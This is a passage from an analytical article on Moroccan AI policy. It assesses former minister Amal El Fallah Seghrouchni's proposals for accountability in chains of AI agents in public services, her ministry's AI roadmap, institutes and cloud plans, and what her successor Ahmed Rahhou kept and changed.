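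One advantage she did not mention is that the method records what each agent received and passed on, so investigators can often find the faulty step without understanding the billions of parameters inside a model. But it identifies causes without assigning blame. The claim would also have succeeded if the second agent had accepted incomes of exactly 3,000 dirhams, so both rules caused the refusal, and someone still has to decide which was wrong. Causes are also harder to establish when agents use language models, because those agents may behave differently each time. If 90 of 100 repeat runs ended in refusal with the rounding and 10 of 100 without it, the rounding would clearly matter, but investigators could not be sure it caused one particular family's refusal.

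She also asked for three legal obligations. The first is structured documentation of who does what, how and when in a chain of agents, especially in public services. Without such records, nobody could draw the graph. This looks like the easiest of the three to implement, since software can log messages automatically.

The second is a clearly identified human responsible for every decision that affects people's rights. This would solve much of her original problem, because a citizen would know whom to hold responsible before anyone had traced the fault. It also qualifies her claim that no human is behind the decision, since somebody chose to deploy the agents and a ministry can put an official in charge of them. The danger is that the official could end up approving decisions without reviewing them. At five minutes per case, checking all 52 million transactions would take about 2,700 people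 working full time. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the same session that the person overseeing an AI system needs authority, competence, time and independence, as well as the power to change or stop it. Including those conditions would strengthen her proposal.

Her third obligation is a right to effective redress within a period that matches the speed of AI systems, though she set no deadline. If an agent can stop a payment in seconds, a year-long appeal is little use to a family that needs the money for rent. She ended by saying that an algorithm's operational autonomy must never become autonomy from the law, as أبوالخيرات reported.

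### Is it necessary to find the fault?

Strict liability is an older legal answer to accidents with complicated causes. The manufacturer of a defective product pays for the harm even if it was not careless, so the victim doesn't need to find out which engineer made the mistake. If this works for cars, much of the tracing El Fallah Seghrouchni called for may be unnecessary, at least for compensating victims.

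The European Union is extending this approach to AI agents through Directive 2024/2853, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the directive treats software as a product, and a company that develops an agent or sells it under its own brand as the manufacturer. The company is liable without fault when a defect causes injury, psychological harm or the destruction of non-professional data, and it cannot exclude this liability by contract. This helps someone injured by a faulty medical agent more than a causal graph would. The victim must still show a defect and a link to the harm, but courts may presume these where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

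The directive offers much less help in the cases she was talking about. It doesn't cover financial losses, so the family that missed out on a benefit would get nothing from it. ActuIA gives the commercial example of JPMorgan Chase, which warned in October 2026 that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear any financial losses themselves. The directive is also about products that companies put on the market, while her example was a state making decisions about its own citizens. It is not Moroccan law, though it will matter to Moroccan companies that sell agents in Europe.

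Compensation doesn't correct the system either. In the illustration above, a government could pay for all 259,000 errors and make about as many the next year. Strict liability gives companies a financial reason to look for their own faults, but to find them they need the records and causal analysis she proposed. Suppliers who share liability also need these to decide how much each should pay.

The best answer to her problem is probably to require the state to put right any wrongful decision by its agents, whichever agent caused it, and then trace the fault to prevent a repeat. Her second and third obligations come close to this. She made the problem sound harder than it is by first asking which agent to blame, even though an agent can't pay compensation or reopen a file.

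### Military AI and loss of control

El Fallah Seghrouchni also sits on the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an international expert group that the Dutch government initiated in 2023. Her commissioner's page at HCSS describes her career and her interest in ethics, gender and social justice, but not her opinions on military AI. The commission's conclusions are weak evidence of her own position on, for example, autonomous weapons, because members of such commissions negotiate a joint text and may accept recommendations they would not have written themselves. Her radar research with Thales gives her relevant technical experience, but it doesn't show her position either.

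In context, her line about an algorithm's autonomy concerned legal responsibility for systems that a government has chosen to use and could still switch off. Neither of her contributions in Geneva dealt with loss of control over advanced AI, meaning systems that people can no longer correct or shut down.

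## What was done while she was minister?

When El Fallah Seghrouchni spoke in Geneva in July 2026, she had been in government for more than 20 months. Her ministry had announced an AI strategy, a network of institutes and a new digital law, but some of these had progressed much further than others.

### The post and what came with it

El Fallah Seghrouchni was a minister delegate, a rank below full minister. In Morocco, a minister delegate runs a field on behalf of a more senior member of the government, who delegates the necessary powers. Aziz Akhannouch, then head of government, delegated hers. She could draft bills, sign agreements and start programmes, but a bill still needed the approval of the whole government and then of parliament. Other ministries kept control of their own services and budgets.

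She also inherited the Digital Morocco 2030 strategy. The government unveiled it in September 2024, a month before the king appointed her on 23 October, according to African Business' *Morocco prepares for future with five-year digital plan*. The strategy aims for faster online public services, more foreign investment and a larger start-up sector.

This makes it hard to say which results are hers. For example, exports of offshored services (work that staff in Morocco do for foreign clients) reached 27.08 billion dirhams, about $2.7 billion, in 2025. That already exceeded the 2026 target, according to Le 360's *PLF 2027*, which summarises the note accompanying the 2027 finance bill. But these exports had grown by almost 20% a year since 2022, well before she became minister.

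### A target of 100 billion dirhams

Her ministry's main addition was a national plan for AI. It started with a national conference in July 2025, where participants recommended using AI in public services, building powerful data centres and exporting AI products instead of only importing them. The ministry then wrote a roadmap, AI Made in Morocco, and presented it on 12 January 2026. She described these steps in a written answer to a member of parliament, which Ahdath.info reported in June 2026.

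The roadmap has three parts, according to *New 'AI Made in Morocco' strategy aims for $10 billion impact* in Middle East AI News. One covers regulation and infrastructure, another skills, research and industry, and the last the use of AI and Morocco's position abroad. AI is supposed to add 100 billion dirhams to GDP and create 50,000 jobs by 2030, iAfrica reported.

The 100 billion dirhams is about 6% of Morocco's current GDP, or 2 million dirhams for each new job. The offshoring sector exports about 162,000 dirhams' worth of services per job. The comparison is rough because exports and GDP measure different things, but a roughly twelvefold gap suggests that most of the 100 billion would have to come from existing businesses becoming more productive rather than from a new AI industry. Such gains are hard to separate from other influences on productivity, so the government may struggle to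 show in 2030 whether it met the target.

Her other target, which is easier to check, was for Morocco to be among the world's top 50 countries in AI by 2030. She said at the January event that she wanted this, according to L'Economiste's *AI made in Morocco is on the move*. In her written answer, she said Morocco ranked 87th in the 2025 index of governments' readiness for AI, up 14 places. If she had that index in mind, Morocco has another 37 places to climb.

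بنزين (2026) reported in *المغرب للذكاء الاصطناعي 2030* that the ministry presented an update of the roadmap on 8 September 2026, two weeks before the election. On 9 September, Mokhliss (2026) wrote in *Le Maroc pose les premières briques de son infrastructure nationale d’IA* that the roadmap was beginning to produce its first results.

### The Jazari Institutes

The roadmap's largest research project is a network of centres named after the medieval engineer al-Jazari. Each centre is meant to bring universities, companies and public bodies together around one field or region. El Fallah Seghrouchni launched the coordinating centre, Jazari Root, at the January event.

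On 10 March 2026, El Fallah Seghrouchni's ministry and the ministries for industry and finance signed an agreement in Fez to found an institute for industry, according to Njoya (2026), in *Morocco Creates JAZARI Industry X.0 Institute to Support AI Integration in Industry*. Four universities also joined, as Middle East AI News reported in *Morocco to create JAZARI Industry X.0 Institute*. The institute is meant to turn academic research into tools that factories can use. In August, Morocco World News described another institute, for education, which would develop AI tools for schools and train teachers to use them.

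Some institutes were launched before they were working. In November 2026 her successor, Ahmed Rahhou, told parliament that he wanted to speed up the network so that four of its components could start work soon, according to Le 360's *IA, internet rural, administration… Les grands chantiers annoncés par Ahmed Rahhou*. The planned Jazari Root data centre in Rabat is scheduled for 2027 to 2029 in the finance bill's note.

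### The UN hub, training and public services

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly in New York, the ministry and the UN Development Programme launched the Digital for Sustainable Development Hub. Its planned budget was $38 million over three years, or nearly $13 million a year, several times what AI Movement had available to spend in 2023. The hub is meant to develop digital tools for Morocco and other Arab and African countries. In her written answer nine months later, El Fallah Seghrouchni still described its regional role as something expected and gave no figures for money spent or tools completed.

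She said a training programme for children aged 8 to 18 held its first courses in October 2025, in youth centres in all 12 regions, and reached 740 children. Another programme, with the national football federation, aims to train about 200,000 young people, but in June 2026 she said its pilot projects were still to come. The ministry also ran an AI hackathon during Ramadan 2026, which drew 4,000 applications and accepted 358 participants in 94 teams. Thirteen of the teams received support afterwards.

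The ministry's most useful project for citizens may be its use of machine learning to read Morocco's 30 million paper birth certificates, many of which are badly written. El Fallah Seghrouchni told African Business in 2025 that accuracy had reached about 88%. If she meant whole certificates, about 3.6 million would still need correcting, but if she meant single entries, such as a name or a date, many more certificates would contain at least one mistake. She also wanted people who cannot read to be able to send public offices spoken requests, which software would transcribe. About a quarter of Moroccans, and 38% of those in rural areas, could not read in 2024.

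Start-up funding had progressed further than the institutes. By October 2026 the government had mobilised nearly 1.2 billion dirhams through two schemes, according to the finance bill's note. The larger scheme, worth 758 million dirhams, had attracted 102 expressions of interest, and six organisations had been selected to support young companies. The funding was only then reaching the contract stage, according to the note, so start-ups had not necessarily received the money.

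### The sovereign cloud and foreign suppliers

A sovereign cloud is a set of data centres and services in which a state keeps its data under its own control. Part of the legal basis is Decree 2-24-921, which sets conditions for public bodies and operators of vital infrastructure that use cloud providers for sensitive data. The decree dates from October 2024, the month she was appointed, so the government must have prepared most of it before she took office.

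The cloud was mostly a plan when she left. The government intends to issue a "Cloud First" circular in 2027, making the cloud the default for every new digital project in the administration. It also plans to move existing systems to secure national infrastructure. This requires data centres, and Morocco's market for them was still modest in July 2026, according to Le 360's *Data centers au Maroc*.

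| Project | Size | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangier region, proposed by the investment firm Lloyds Capital | $16.6 billion | proposal, 2025 | African Business |
| Igoudar campus, Dakhla | 500 megawatts | framework agreement, 7 April 2026 | Le 360 |
| "Sovereign AI factory" with Nexus Core Systems Morocco | no size given | protocol signed | Le 360 |
| Jazari Root, Rabat | 50 megawatts | planned for 2027 to 2029 | Le 360 |

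Foreign firms had a large part in these plans. El Fallah Seghrouchni said the Tangier project might include Nvidia, the American chipmaker, and she welcomed a research centre in Casablanca where the American software company Oracle employed 1,300 Moroccans. She was also negotiating with the European Commission over an AI factory.

This is awkward for a policy of digital sovereignty. A data centre in Tangier would keep data on Moroccan soil, but Morocco would still depend on imported chips. If an American company ran the service, a US court could order it to hand over data stored there. The government's 2027 finance bill lists technological dependence among the risks of AI, alongside cyberattacks and the demand for energy and water, according to allAfrica's *Intelligence artificielle et souveraineté numérique* (2026).

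El Fallah Seghrouchni answered with the "hybrid approach" she had set out in Washington, in which a state controls its critical systems and sensitive data but cooperates on the rest. She also told African Business that three data centres, in the north, Benguérir and Dakhla, would more than cover Morocco's needs and let it serve other countries.

Her answer is convincing on hardware, since hardly any country makes its own advanced chips, but weaker on services, where dependence is partly due to contracts. AUSIM, the association of Moroccan organisations that use information systems, took up this point in a July 2026 white paper that covers, among other subjects, "reversibility", a customer's ability to leave a cloud provider and take its data with it. A ministry that can do this is in a much better position than one that cannot, even with the same American supplier.

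### The laws that did not pass

Morocco's main law on personal data dates from 2009. El Khyat (2026), in *Morocco wants to update its data privacy laws for the AI era*, reported in November that the country wanted to revise it. So the 2009 law remained in force throughout El Fallah Seghrouchni's term, while her ministry promoted AI in offices that hold records on the whole population.

Others called for stronger rules while she was in office. In a July 2026 column, *Le Maroc de la citoyenneté numérique a besoin d'une nouvelle génération*, Jraifi questioned whether the law was keeping pace with technology and argued for a new generation of digital legislation. *IA et démocratie* (Benyahia, 2026) reports that a forum of Moroccan engineers called for a national ethical framework in August.

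El Fallah Seghrouchni agreed that Morocco needed new law. In June 2026 she told parliament that her ministry was preparing a bill on digital administration, with provisions on AI that took account of data protection and security. In July she spoke about a bill called X.0, which would require designers to build security and privacy into projects from the start. The two may be the same bill. She said that X.0 was struggling to get through because "it bothers a lot of people", and that she was fighting for it, according to Le 360's *Souveraineté numérique*, which summarises a report in the newspaper Les Inspirations Eco. The summary does not identify the bill's opponents.

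Her reply shows that she had not ignored the problem, but it gave citizens no new protection. The government planned how the administration would use AI faster than it wrote rules for that use. This is risky because systems are expensive to change once a ministry has bought and installed them.

In June 2026 Hanaa Belkheir explained a bill to create a national AI agency, as Chaker (2026) reported in *Proposition de loi pour créer une Agence nationale de l’IA*. It was a *proposition de loi*, a bill from members of parliament rather than the government. El Fallah Seghrouchni was meanwhile working on a directorate for AI and emerging technologies inside her ministry. An agency with some independence would be better placed to criticise the government's systems, but a directorate could be quicker to set up.

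In June 2026 parliament's justice committee examined the government's response to the 2024 report of the ombudsman, who handles complaints against the administration. El Fallah Seghrouchni told the committee that she would introduce a common standard for measuring how far each public body had gone digital, according to Alyaoum24. The idea was sensible but late, because a standard introduced in 2024 would have given the ministry a baseline for measuring its own results.

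### Was Morocco among the first to adopt the UNESCO Recommendation?

El Fallah Seghrouchni told parliament that Morocco was the first country to adopt the UNESCO text. Taken literally, this is misleading, because UNESCO's member states adopted it together.

She may have meant applying the Recommendation. Morocco has completed UNESCO's readiness assessment, which many member states have not. But completing an assessment doesn't show that a government has carried out the suggested reforms, and Morocco still had no AI law when she left office. It is more accurate to say that Morocco was relatively early to examine its readiness than that it was early to apply the Recommendation.

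### The end of her term

The Authenticity and Modernity Party came first in Morocco's parliamentary elections on 23 September 2026, with 97 seats, and formed a coalition with three other parties. El Fallah Seghrouchni was not in the government that the king appointed on 16 October. It had 32 members and was led by Fatima Ezzahra El Mansouri, the first woman to lead a Moroccan government, according to Le 360's *Une équipe élargie, politique, rajeunie et renouvelée*.

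Hespress reported that at the handover on 19 October, she credited the ministry with Digital Morocco 2030, the national AI conference, the AI roadmap and a national plan for reforming the administration. She said the roadmap would take Morocco from consuming technology to producing it.

Three of the four items are plans, and the other is a conference that led to one of them. The government had launched Digital Morocco 2030 before she became minister, so she can take credit at most for continuing it. But the AI roadmap was only nine months old, and no minister could have built a network of institutes and a national cloud in that time. It is unclear what she has done since the handover.

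### What Rahhou has kept and changed

The new government gave the field a higher rank. Rahhou is a full minister with artificial intelligence in his title, and Aïcha Ghellaa, a minister delegate under him, handles administrative reform. Critics objected that he was 68 and had the wrong profile for the job. Le 360's *Ahmed Rahhou au ministère de l’IA* countered that he had experience with computer systems, digital transformation and running large companies.

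He has kept most of his predecessor's programme. On 16 November he told parliament that AI Made in Morocco and Digital Morocco 2030 would guide his work, and that he would prioritise projects with a tangible effect. According to allAfrica's *Le gouvernement mise sur la formation, les infrastructures et la souveraineté numérique* (2026), Ghellaa said the ministry would continue training AI technicians, which the previous government had started. The government also plans language models for Darija and Amazigh, Morocco's Berber language. Rahhou wants to mobilise 2.5 billion dirhams for start-ups, about twice the sum in the finance bill's account of 2026.

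On 10 November he said that work on an official framework for AI had begun, Hespress reported. A week later he told Hespress that the law was still under discussion. It would forbid some uses of AI, such as using someone's voice or image without consent. Others would need a permit, a declaration or monitoring, and the rest would be unrestricted. He thought Morocco would probably not adopt social scoring.

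The law would place no specific obligations on global companies such as OpenAI, because Rahhou regards them as only service providers. He said that other countries with AI laws, including those in the European Union, had taken the same approach. This is only partly true of the EU, whose AI Act sorts uses by risk but also imposes duties on companies that develop AI models, including foreign ones.

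The difference matters for some of the harms that worried El Fallah Seghrouchni. If a video feed manipulates a child, the company that designed the feed is at fault, not the user, so a law that regulates only users would not address the harm. Such a law could work better for AI agents in public services, where the ministry is the user and the law could impose the obligations she had proposed in Geneva.

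That question may soon matter in practice. According to Hespress, Rahhou said his ministry was developing one AI agent to guide businesses through official procedures and another to search legal texts and help draft laws and decrees. He also announced trials of AI for processing files and supporting decisions, which the ministry will extend only after measuring their effect on productivity, quality and waiting times. Those measurements would address one criticism of the previous two years, but they would not show whether the system had treated a particular applicant lawfully.
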